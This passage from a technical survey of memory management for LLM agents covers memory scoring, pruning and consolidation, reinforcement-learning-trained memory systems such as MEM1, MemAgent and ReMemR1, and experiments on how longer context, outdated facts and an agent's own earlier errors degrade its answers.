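After each task, the harness adds to the success or failure counter of every memory it retrieved. It can add more for memories that probably had more influence. If it weights them all equally, a memory's score is the agent's success rate on tasks where the harness retrieved that memory. A memory retrieved in 20 tasks, three of which succeeded, scores 0.15. A memory that has not yet been retrieved scores 0.5.

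The harness needs both counters because the ratio alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Eight successes and two failures give 0.8, and so do 80 and 20. In his experiments, Simsek doesn't classify a memory until the harness has retrieved it at least ten times. The memory then counts as low in value if its ratio is below 0.4, high if it is above 0.6, and mixed in between.

He tested the score in simulations without a live agent. In the simplest, he gave each of 100 memories a known usefulness, and the simulated agent retrieved eight at random for each task. After 2,000 tasks, the rank correlation between the scores and the memories' known usefulness was 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. After 10,000 tasks, it was 0.89.

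In another simulation, using real sentences and embedding search, one memory described Czechoslovakia before it split in 1993. It correctly answered the early geography questions, and its score reached about 0.97. After the first 100 tasks, the questions changed and the memory gave wrong answers. Its score took about 200 more tasks to fall below 0.4 and ended at 0.17 after 3,000 tasks. The failures alone lowered the score, without any rule marking the fact as out of date.

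The score measures association, and Simsek shows two ways it can mislead:

- **Difficulty.** A specialist memory that the agent needs only for hard tasks will appear in many failures. In one simulation, this made the scores rank memories in partly the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.33. Comparing only hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14.
- **Company.** A useless memory can earn credit by appearing alongside a useful one. When the agent always retrieved two such memories together, both scored about 0.49. They separated meaningfully only when the useful one appeared alone in about 30% of tasks.

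The second problem also arose in the simulation with real sentences. A general note on Python lists scored 0.77, the same as the note on reversing a list that answered the question. The embedding search tended to retrieve both. *MEMOIR* (2026) tries to assign credit to individual memories, partly by estimating what would have happened without them. Its more careful estimates take longer, so the method is less simple than keeping two counters.

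### Consolidating, then deleting

Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Sleep*, have the agent draw lessons from its failed attempts and then delete the records of them. Every ten tasks, or whenever failures suddenly increase, the agent stops to "sleep":

1. It groups its recent failures by similarity.
2. It turns each group into one short rule.
3. It deletes the records from which it drew the rules.

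A rule weakens over time unless new experience reinforces it, and the harness removes it once it becomes too weak. A rule that holds in three different contexts becomes a rule for a category of tasks, and one that holds in five becomes general.

On LoCoMo, the method reached 72.8% accuracy, 7.6 points above ordinary retrieval, and the store leveled off at about 472 entries instead of 675. In a simulation based on SWE-bench issues, the solve rate rose from 40.0% to 49.1%, but a simulated result is weak evidence of how a real coding agent would perform.

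A third test checked whether agents used the current version of facts that had changed. Accuracy was 92.5% when a language model identified conflicts between entries, compared with 80.6% for ordinary retrieval without pruning. A simpler version that looked for keywords scored slightly below that baseline, at 79.5%. Even deletion based on perfect knowledge of which values were outdated reached only 88.4%, because it removed every text containing an old value, including those that announced the change. For pruning outdated facts, a model's judgment clearly beat a simple rule.

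The method also failed on one LoCoMo conversation. The agent had been getting 35% of its answers wrong, and these failures triggered 21 rounds of sleep, which removed 43% of the store. It finished 19.5 points below the agent without pruning. Chauhan and colleagues concluded that they had been too quick to assume that a memory involved in a failure had caused it. When failures came from hard questions, the agent deleted good memories and made the questions even harder to answer. Simsek found the same confusion between difficulty and bad memories, but here it led to deletion.

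### When a deleted detail matters later

Supporters of keeping the full record object that a discarded detail may matter later. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) notes that in a coding task, this could be a name or a fragment of code that did not stand out when it first appeared. To limit such losses, Anthropic advises developers to make sure summaries include everything relevant before trying to shorten them.

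Supporters of masking reply that the agent can usually fetch the detail again. The file is still on disk, and the masked history still shows the command that opened it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.6-27B fetched masked content again about twice per run and took five more steps, without a measurable drop in bugs solved. Zhang and colleagues' search agents could reopen any page they had visited, but they mostly returned to the newest or the first. On questions they answered correctly without masking but incorrectly with it, they used many more tokens repeating searches and reopening pages.

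An agent can fetch masked content again only if the source still exists and the agent realizes it needs the content. It can reread an unchanged file, but it can't easily recover the output of a test it ran before editing the code, or the earlier version of a web page that has since changed. A searchable log outside the context, like GrepMem's, would let a harness mask freely without losing anything permanently.

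Deleting an entry from a memory store is riskier than masking, because the store may hold the only copy. A harness can reduce the risk by hiding a suspect entry from retrieval instead of erasing it. Simsek recommends hiding memories with persistently low scores or having a person review them, since a low score may only mean that the agent used the memory on difficult tasks.

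## The case for training the agent to manage its own memory

A pruning rule that suits one agent can fail for another, as the ten-turn window did in OpenHands. Supporters of training conclude that what to keep depends on the task and that a model should learn this from results. They also doubt that instructions alone can teach it. On research questions, for instance, GrepMem's model benefited from its searchable log only after training.

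The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Nobody has to label which facts were worth keeping. Many of these systems use a version called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times. In its simplest form, attempt i out of G receives the credit

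$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

where R is the score. If one of four attempts scores 1 and the others 0, the successful attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then makes the text of the successful attempt more likely, including any notes the model wrote along the way.

### MEM1: one state, rewritten every turn

Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, trained a model to keep everything it needs in one short text, called the internal state. Each turn works as follows:

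1. The model reads the task, its current state, its last search query and the results of that search.
2. It writes a new state, which merges the old one with anything useful in the results and reasons about what to do next.
3. It writes another query or the final answer.
4. The harness deletes the old state, query and results. After a new search, it adds the new results and a reminder of how many turns are left.

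The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on four Nvidia GPUs. Each training task combined two questions from existing datasets, which the model had to answer by searching Wikipedia. The model earned a point for each exactly correct answer and nothing for keeping its state short. Because the harness deleted everything except the state, the model could earn points only if the state held the facts it needed.

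Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on up to 16 questions at once and compared it with Qwen2.5-14B, a model twice as large that kept its full history but had no such training. Peak tokens measure the length of the longest context in a run, excluding the system prompt.

| Questions per task | Correct, MEM1 | Correct, 14B model | Peak tokens, MEM1 | Peak tokens, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
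| 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 640 | 1,560 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 1.55 | 801 | 4,470 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 1,040 | 3,840 |

With 16 questions, MEM1 gave 3.5 times as many correct answers in 29% of the time, and its peak context was 3.7 times smaller. An untrained 7B model with the same prompt and deletions averaged only 0.40 correct answers, so most of the gain came from training.

Still, two correct answers out of 16 is a poor result, and barely more than MEM1 managed with eight questions. Memory may not be the only cause, since the agents had at most 20 turns, hardly more than one search per question. On single questions from Wikipedia, MEM1 also scored slightly lower (40.5% against 44.5%) than Search-R1, an agent trained to search while keeping its whole history. MEM1's peak context was about half as long.

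### MemAgent: reading in chunks

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen et al., 2025) applies the same idea to documents too long for the context window. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time, together with the question and a memory of up to 1,024 tokens. After each chunk it writes a new memory that replaces the old one. At the end it answers from the question and the final memory alone, so a window of about 8,000 tokens is enough for a document of any length.

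A document of 3.5 million tokens takes 700 such calls. Each call has at most 8,192 tokens, so attention compares at most 700 × 8,192², or about 47 billion, pairs of tokens. Reading the document in one pass would involve about 12 trillion pairs, about 260 times as many. But the model has to write up to 700 memories one after another, and it has to reread the document for each new question because it chose what to keep based on the previous one.

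After training on documents of about 60,000 tokens, the 14B version of MemAgent answered 80.5% of questions correctly at 7,000 tokens and 71.1% at 3.5 million. The accuracy of a version of Qwen2.5-14B with a million-token window fell from 60.2% at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000. MemAgent's success depends on training as well as chunking. When Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested it with a 3B model in *Look Back to Reason Forward*, the untrained version's accuracy fell from 60.2% with 50 documents to 14.1% with 6,400, while the trained version's fell only from 70.3% to 58.8%.

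Overwriting causes a problem when an early detail becomes relevant only later. One of Shi and colleagues' examples asks whether the director of *Is There Justice?* or the director of *The Barrier of Flames* died first. The first chunk gives 1944 as the year of Stuart Paton's death but doesn't identify him as the director of either film, so MemAgent leaves the date out of its memory. Two chunks later, the text names Paton as the director of *Is There Justice?*, but MemAgent can no longer look up the date. It guesses from the films' release years and an unrelated director, and gives the wrong answer.

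Yu and colleagues tested for this weakness by putting some of the key facts at the very beginning of the text and the rest at the very end, and accuracy didn't drop. Shi and colleagues also put the facts far apart, but in the reverse of the order in which the model needed them, and MemAgent's accuracy fell steeply. Order therefore probably matters more than distance. The model can keep a fact in memory through a long document if the fact already looks relevant when the model reads it.

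### ReMemR1: calling back an earlier memory

Shi and colleagues' system, ReMemR1, keeps a copy of every memory the model has written. With each new memory, the model also writes a short query. The harness finds the earlier memory that shares the most words with the query and shows it to the model alongside the next chunk.

The model has to learn which queries to write. When Shi and colleagues instead used the original question as every query, accuracy on HotpotQA fell below MemAgent's for most context lengths, by as much as 7.9 points.

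ReMemR1 can only call back what the model wrote down, because it doesn't search the original document. In the film example, MemAgent never recorded Paton's death, so a callback could not have recovered it. ReMemR1 answered correctly because it had noted the date in its first memory and kept it in every later one. So the example is better evidence that training taught the model to take fuller notes than that the model needed to look back.

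ReMemR1's training uses two levels of reward. The outcome reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The step reward judges each memory as the model writes it, mainly by how many more words of the correct answer y it contains than the previous memory:

$$r_t = \text{recall}(m_t, y) - \text{recall}(m_{t-1}, y)$$

The step reward also includes a bonus when a callback retrieves answer words missing from the current memory and chunk, and a smaller check on formatting. The researchers compare the outcome and step rewards with those of other attempts, and the outcome counts for 80% of the total credit. With 6,400 documents, the 3B model scored 66.1% with this mixture, 63.3% with the outcome reward alone, and 52.0% when the outcome counted for 20%.

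The step reward doesn't help with every kind of fact. The correct answer to the film question is the title *Is There Justice?*. Paton's date of death contains none of those words, so recording the date earns no step reward, even though the answer depends on it.

With 6,400 documents, the 7B version of ReMemR1 scored 80.8% on HotpotQA, compared with 75.8% for MemAgent. Its lead ranged from 0.5 to 7.6 points across eight document lengths, and from 0.9 to 6.9 points on a second dataset that the model had not trained on. Each test used only 128 questions, so five points is about six questions, but ReMemR1 led in all 16 comparisons.

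Finding the old memory took less than 0.2% of the running time, but the whole run took 15% to 48% longer than MemAgent's, mostly because the model has to write a query at every step. At the longest length, each question took about 32 minutes instead of 24.

Training didn't eliminate basic errors. In one failed run, the model kept asking who the president of the United States was, the example query from its instructions. In another, it misread a list of racing cars and recorded that Holden makes Fords and Toyotas. It later read the correct list and added it to its memory but didn't delete the false claim, which it then gave as its answer.

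### Credit for a memory that pays off later

When an agent answers a question correctly on turn 90, it may be because of a note it wrote on turn 12. MemAgent's training, however, gives every memory update in an attempt the same credit, so it penalizes useful notes in failed attempts and rewards useless notes in successful ones. These errors partly cancel out over enough attempts, but learning is slow.

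The problem is harder when a memory store lasts for many sessions. Memory-R1, an early system of this type, trains a model to choose whether to add, update or delete an entry, or leave the store unchanged. According to *Memory Type Varies* (2026), such systems base the reward on the accuracy of later answers, and researchers often train a second model to produce those answers.

Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory-R2* that GRPO's comparison between attempts becomes unfair in this setting. Suppose that in session 2, one attempt stores a user's allergy and another deletes it. In session 5, both make the same sensible edit to memory. If a later question concerns the allergy, only the first attempt succeeds, so training rewards its session 5 edit and punishes the same edit in the second attempt.

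Their solution combines two comparisons:

- The model works through all the sessions several times. The researchers then score each session by the questions whose evidence appeared in it, using the final state of the store. An entry that a later session deleted therefore lowers the score.
- For a random selection of sessions, the model goes back to one saved copy of the store and repeats only that session several times. All these attempts start from the same memories, so differences in their scores come from what the model did in that session.

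The score also falls if the memory store grows too large. Training starts with 8 sessions and moves up to 16 and then 32, because early mistakes affect everything after them. Training needed only two LoCoMo conversations, but each came with many questions labeled with the location of their evidence, and a deployed assistant has no such labels. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) still lists long-term credit assignment as an open problem.

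### Folding away finished subtasks

The systems described so far rewrite a memory at every step or after every chunk. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent decide when a piece of work is finished and its details can be removed. The agent has two extra tools. It calls "branch" to start a subtask, such as finding the file that contains a bug, and "return" to end the subtask with a short message about the outcome. The harness then removes everything between the two calls from the context and keeps only the message.

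The coding agent in the earlier example starts with 5,000 tokens, adds 2,000 per turn and makes 50 calls. If it does the work in five branches of ten calls, and each branch leaves a 500-token message, it reads 750,000 tokens in total, ignoring the calls that open the branches. That compares with 2.7 million under full replay and 1.39 million under masking. Its longest context is 25,000 tokens instead of 103,000. Folding also works well with caching because it removes only the most recent part of the context, so the text before the branch stays the same and its cache remains valid.

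A reward for success alone taught the agent to fold badly. It did too much work in the main thread and often failed to return when a subtask was finished. Sun and colleagues therefore added penalties for three things:

- working outside a branch once the main thread has filled half the context window;
- doing work in a branch that doesn't belong to its subtask, as judged by GPT-5-nano;
- making a tool call that fails.

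They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, with each method. The folding and summarizing agents had a window of 32,768 tokens, which they could fill about ten times. The full-history agent had a window of 327,680 tokens.

| Method | Research questions, untrained (%) | Research questions, trained (%) | Software bugs, untrained (%) | Software bugs, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
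| Summarizing when full | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Folding, reward for success only | 42.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
| Folding, with penalties | 42.0 | 62.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |

Before training, folding performed worse than keeping the full context, which supports the view that a model has to learn to manage its context. After training, folding scored eight points higher on the BrowseComp-Plus research questions, a difference of only 12 questions out of 150. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 0.6 points higher, a difference of three bugs out of 500.

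The trained agent kept its main thread to about 8,000 tokens on both tests, but it made 19 tool calls per research question instead of 13, and 97 per bug instead of 73. On the hardest research questions, it generated over 160,000 tokens of text, up from about 100,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from searching longer, which a small context makes possible.

### Training agents to use ordinary files

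*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) argues that special memory tools are a mistake. Language models are trained on a great deal of code and many shell commands, but on no examples of a newly invented "store memory" tool. The paper's agent gets a folder and a shell, and uses ordinary commands to write, search and edit notes. When its context fills up, it writes the state of its work to a file, and the harness starts a new context in which the agent can read that file and any others it has saved.

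The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four kinds of task at once: a series of related purchases, software repair, research questions and building machine-learning models. They also trained agents with two rival methods, using the same tasks and the same number of attempts. CompactionRL trains an agent to write summaries, and AgeMem trains it to use six dedicated tools for operations such as storing and deleting memories.

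| Method | Shopping (%) | Software repair (%) | Research questions (%) | Machine learning (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with files | 11.6 | 10.9 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| Mem0, untrained | 15.6 | 14.8 | 37.5 | 10.9 | 19.7 |
| AgeMem | 16.7 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| CompactionRL | 97.5 | 19.5 | 50.8 | 24.2 | 48.0 |
| Files, trained | 97.1 | 26.6 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 54.4 |

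AgeMem's low average fits the argument about unfamiliar tools. During training, the model tried its memory tools in 53 of 261,941 responses, and it never stored an entry, retrieved it and used it. An agent that never tries a tool can't learn from the results. The model with files did so in 8% of attempts early in training and 21% by the end, not counting the file it had to write whenever its context filled up.

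Two further experiments suggest that the notes themselves mattered. When the researchers blanked the saved files the first time the context filled up, average success fell by 14.1 points. When they excluded the memory-related responses from training, success reached only 21.1%, little better than without training.

However, memory doesn't explain all the gains. On software repair, AgeMem hardly used its memory, yet its score rose from about 11% to 26.6%, the same score as the agent with files. Practice at repairing software could account for that whole improvement.

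### Transfer to unseen tasks

Trained memory skills carry over well to longer versions of the same task. MEM1 was trained on two questions at a time and did better than its rivals on 16, and MemAgent's skills carried over from 60,000 tokens to 3.5 million. Sun and colleagues trained their agent with at most ten branches, but it opened about 33 on average when given 50 questions at once.

There is less evidence about kinds of task the agents weren't trained on. MEM1 learned to search a fixed copy of Wikipedia and then did about as well on the live web as DeepResearcher, an agent trained for web search. But Zhou and colleagues trained a separate version of MEM1 for online shopping. MemAgent, which was trained on question answering, also improved slightly at summarizing reports and meetings.

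Luo and colleagues tested their agents on SWE-bench Verified, where training raised a 4B model's score from 7.6% to 15.8% and a 9B model's from 14.8% to 27.6%. The trained 9B model beat a 122B model without this training, which scored 22.0%. But the training included thousands of similar software repairs, and as the AgeMem result suggests, the models may simply have become better at programming.

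### The cost of training

Comparisons of tokens or seconds per question leave out training. Shi and colleagues trained the 7B version of ReMemR1 on 32 Nvidia H800 chips for 80 hours, or 2,560 chip-hours, and the 3B version took 1,600. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, training the 7B version would cost about $5,100. That adds about $5.10 per question if the model answers a thousand questions, and about half a cent if it answers a million.

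Training agents that act in an environment also requires many complete attempts. Luo and colleagues' 4B model made 12,800 attempts, and each could involve running tests or training a small machine-learning model. A developer who switches to a newer base model has to repeat the training, whereas a pruning rule or a searchable log needs little more than retuning.

Training also requires tasks that a program or another model can score, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that many open-ended tasks offer no clear reward. The developer also needs access to the model's parameters, so these experiments use open models with 3 to 36 billion parameters. A stronger model may make the training unnecessary. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with its full history and no memory training answered 79.3% of the research questions and fixed 71.8% of the bugs, compared with 62.0% and 58.0% for the trained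 folding agent.

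## Does extra context make answers worse?

Supporters of retrieval, pruning and trained memory expect a shorter context to improve answers as well as save money, but the results so far conflict. Masking old tool output raised some search agents' scores by more than ten points, but it lowered the solve rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking. One reason for the conflict is that a context with extra material may just be longer, or it may contain irrelevant text, outdated facts that compete with current ones, or the agent's own earlier mistakes. An ordinary trajectory mixes all four, so the most informative experiments change one and hold the others fixed.

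### Length alone

Early research focused on where in the context a fact appears. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models use evidence near the beginning or end of a long input better than evidence in the middle.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer input hurts performance even when the model can find everything it needs. They took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the evidence and the question, keeping the evidence in one piece at the beginning, where it is easiest to find. To check retrieval, they separately asked each model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With the longest filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering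 them fell by 24.2%.

That filler consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model. The researchers therefore tried blank spaces, and then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it at all. In the masked version, the model worked from the same text as in the short problem, with the evidence and question further apart. Accuracy still fell on every task:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler (%) | Change with 30,000 masked tokens (points) | Mistral-7B, no filler (%) | Change with 30,000 masked tokens (points) |
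|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

The distance between the evidence and the question does not fully explain the drop. When the researchers put the blank spaces before the evidence, leaving it right next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. They link the drop to a bias from training that makes models handle text worse at some positions than at others. If so, better training should reduce the harm.

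Larger models of the time lost less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on the math problems and 1.0 on the multiple-choice questions, and still added the numbers perfectly. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on the multiple-choice questions but gained 6.2 on the math. The paper's figures for Claude are hard to trust because the text and table give different model versions, and the results for two unrelated tasks are identical.

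Du and colleagues also tried a simple remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new, short context containing only the recitation and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's math score from 35.5% to 66.7%. Part of that gain came from the reciting itself, since the method also added 5.6 points without filler. GPT-4o gained at most four points on questions about long collections of documents. MemR3 similarly discards the passages it has retrieved and keeps only its list of evidence.

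### Irrelevant memories

Irrelevant text in a memory store can do harm before the model reads it, because it can displace the evidence in the search results. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, measured this by keeping the evidence for each LongMemEval question fixed and adding up to 400 irrelevant conversations, which increased the average history from 4,200 tokens to 1.03 million. They counted a run as a success only if the answer was correct and the agent had queried its memory no more than twice.

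| Memory system | Model | Success with evidence only (%) | Success with 400 irrelevant conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 58.2 |
| HippoRAG | Qwen3-32B | 82.6 | 63.5 |
| HippoRAG | Qwen3-235B | 84.8 | 68.8 |
| LiCoMemory | Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 52.2 |
| LiCoMemory | Qwen3-32B | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| LiCoMemory | Qwen3-235B | 81.4 | 80.1 |

HippoRAG searches once and returns a fixed number of passages. Its agents never went over the limit of two queries, so every failure was a wrong answer. These failures most likely happened because irrelevant passages displaced the evidence from the search results as the store grew. A larger model helped only a little, since it can't use evidence that the search didn't return.

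LiCoMemory, which organizes memories in a hierarchy and lets the agent search it in several steps, held steady with the two larger models. Qwen3-8B did badly with it from the start, mainly because it kept searching. Even when the store held only the evidence, 37.2% of its runs exceeded two queries. With a limit of five queries, it reached 63.1% on the largest store.

Mem0 had a similar problem with Qwen3-32B. The share of runs over the limit rose from 46.0% to 83.6% as the store grew. Some of those runs may have ended in correct answers, but they would have been slower and more expensive. On LoCoMo, irrelevant conversations harmed HippoRAG and LiCoMemory less. Distractors also had little measurable effect on success in Reddy's test of TraceRetain, although they crowded useful memories out of the search results.

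These experiments test how well an agent finds evidence in a large store, whereas a model that reads the whole record always has the evidence in its input. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, Ding and Wu (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash either a full series of conversations or only the relevant ones. It answered 88.8% of questions correctly with the full series and 93.3% with only the relevant conversations. The test had only 56 series, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the real difference could be close to zero.

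The content of the added memories seems to matter more than their number. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) added two, four or eight memories of a single type to travel-planning tasks in which a user's preference had changed. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, retrieved three memories for each decision. Harmless additions had little effect. When the additions repeated the old preference or contradicted the new one, the agent became much less likely to adopt the valid change, and it hardly improved at keeping preferences that should have stayed the same.

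Ding and colleagues traced the failures to two stages. Sometimes the new preference never reached the context, and sometimes the model followed the old preference even though the new one was in context. Keyword search was especially prone to errors when memories repeated the same wording, and embedding search when many memories had similar meanings.

### Outdated facts that compete with current ones

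In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the second stage with a test in which a memory consists of numbered statements, and a later statement replaces an earlier one on the same subject. For example, if an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, the correct answer is Kyd, regardless of who really wrote the play.

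For each of 74 questions with such a conflict, the researchers prepared two contexts of four statements. The first contained the latest statement and three unrelated ones. The second was the same, except that the outdated version replaced one of the unrelated statements. The prompt stated that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

| Model | Correct with three unrelated statements | Correct with the outdated rival and two unrelated statements | Answers that switched to the outdated value |
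|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 33 of 74 (44.6%) | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 65 of 74 (87.8%) | 9 |

The two contexts were almost exactly the same length, so neither length nor the number of statements can explain the drop. All 50 new errors gave the outdated value. The researchers had developed the final prompt on the same questions, but they had also tested Qwen2.5 with an earlier prompt that encouraged it to answer "unknown" when unsure. The scores under that prompt were very different, but Qwen2.5 still did much worse when the context included the outdated value, with 12.2% correct compared with 52.7% for the other context.

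Retrieving more text made answers less accurate. With an ordinary keyword search over a history of 455 statements, Qwen2.5 answered 45% of 100 questions correctly when the search returned about four statements, and 32% when it returned about 34. The results included the latest statement every time. On questions where an outdated statement conflicted with the latest one, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2%. The smaller set of results already included the outdated statement, so the extra statements must have made an existing conflict harder to resolve. On a history of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

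The experiment has one serious weakness: the outdated values usually agree with what the model learned in training, while the updates contradict it. For example, one update changes the capital of France from Paris to Harare, so a model that answers "Paris" may be relying on its general knowledge as well as on the old statement. Both models gave the updated answer every time when the old statement was absent, so general knowledge alone did not mislead them. But the experiment doesn't show how often a model would give an old phone number instead of a new one when it has no prior knowledge of either. The researchers also turned off Qwen3's thinking.

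### StaleBench and the price of its fixes

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses 892 facts from 2010 to 2020 that really changed, such as which team an athlete plays for or who heads a government, with 468 of them reserved for the final test. When a question asks which team Peter Sagan plays for now, a statement naming the cyclist's old team matches the question about as well as one naming his new team. Embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions and the current version first for 46.4%. It almost never retrieved a different fact.

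An obvious fix is to take the best matches and put the newest first. That raised the share with the current version on top to 92.5%. Murshed then gave the top five results to two models and measured their answers, with and without the year of each statement:

| Method | Current version ranked first (%) | Qwen2.5-14B, no years (%) | GLM-4.6, no years (%) | Qwen2.5-14B, with years (%) | GLM-4.6, with years (%) |
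|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 46.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Embedding search, newest first | 92.5 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Search by name, newest first, keeping old versions | 98.9 | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| Search by name, newest first, overwriting old versions | 98.9 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

The last two methods returned the same top statement for all 468 questions. They differed only in whether outdated versions filled some of the places below it. Without years, those outdated versions lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 65.6 points and GLM-4.6's by 29.5. Order also mattered, since sorting by date lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 22.9 points but raised it by 13.9 when the results were reversed. So a developer who checked only whether the search ranked the right statement first could adopt a fix that made the answers worse.

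When the years were visible, both models resolved nearly every conflict, so these results don't show that the models were unable to ignore old facts. Without years, the text didn't indicate which version was current, and the models partly had to guess. Printing the date beside each memory is therefore an effective fix that adds only a few tokens, provided the dates are reliable and the memory system returns them. Mem0 did not return such a date in either of the two versions Murshed tested.

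Overwriting the old version also works, and it cut the store from 995 entries to about 465. But the system has to recognize that two statements describe the same fact. When later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, a method that matched exact full names put the current version first for only 16.9% of questions, down from 97.2%. A method that compared embeddings fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. Matching names approximately, both when storing a statement and when reading the question, reached 83.1%. Overwriting also deletes the history, which the agent may need for questions about the past, and a mistaken match can permanently erase a correct fact.

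A language model can decide what to overwrite, but the accuracy of the answers then depends on which model makes the edits. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model keeps, rewrites or deletes the stored facts closest to each new one, and tested it on 150 facts with Qwen2.5-14B answering the questions. When GLM-4.6 made the edits, 98.0% of the answers were correct. Accuracy was 86.7% when Qwen2.5-14B made them, partly because it deleted facts about people and organizations that the new statement hadn't mentioned.

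Graphiti, a graph memory built on the same design as Zep, correctly marked most outdated facts when new ones arrived, but its default search did not use those marks. Ranking the valid facts first raised accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3%.

### The agent's own mistakes

An agent's context also contains its own earlier output, including any errors. Even a small effect of old errors on new steps can matter in a long task. Suppose a model completes each step correctly with probability p and never repairs a mistake. It completes t steps with probability p to the power t, so the task length at which it succeeds half the time is

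$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 34 at 98%, so one more error per hundred steps halves the length of task the model can manage.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that it falls as a task goes on. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, had made an error in more than half its runs.

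To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

- With an error-free history, any remaining decline had to come from length. Small models still declined, while Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect.
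- As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, including in those three large models.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will follow errors with more errors. Larger models are better at matching the pattern of their context, which may be why greater size doesn't prevent the effect.

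Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their history were all right or all wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking models to check their previous work was much less effective than having them reason before each answer, because the checks used up the context and introduced new errors. Keeping only the latest turns helped Gemma 3 12B, but this works here only because the task requires nothing older than the last total.

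Adding numbers is far simpler than repairing software. The researchers also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These are rough estimates, because the judgments were subjective and an agent may repeat an action for other reasons.

### Getting lost in conversation

In some settings, earlier output still influences reasoning models. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. If the melting rate comes last, a model may already have answered "three hours" and must then change its answer to the correct one, five hours.

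Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. The strongest models kept no larger a share of their single-turn performance than the weak ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 65.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.5% and GPT-4.1 61.8%, while the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64.1% and 60.8%. When models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% on average, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

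Most of the decline came from inconsistency. A model's best runs were only 16% worse than before, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The models answered too early, guessed missing details, and then relied on those guesses.

One extra test separates the harm done by the earlier conversation from the difficulty of piecing the instruction together. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated every piece of the instruction in a single message. This reminder raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model had scored 90.9% when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The remaining 14-point gap is a fair estimate of how much the earlier turns lowered the score even though the model had just read everything it needed.

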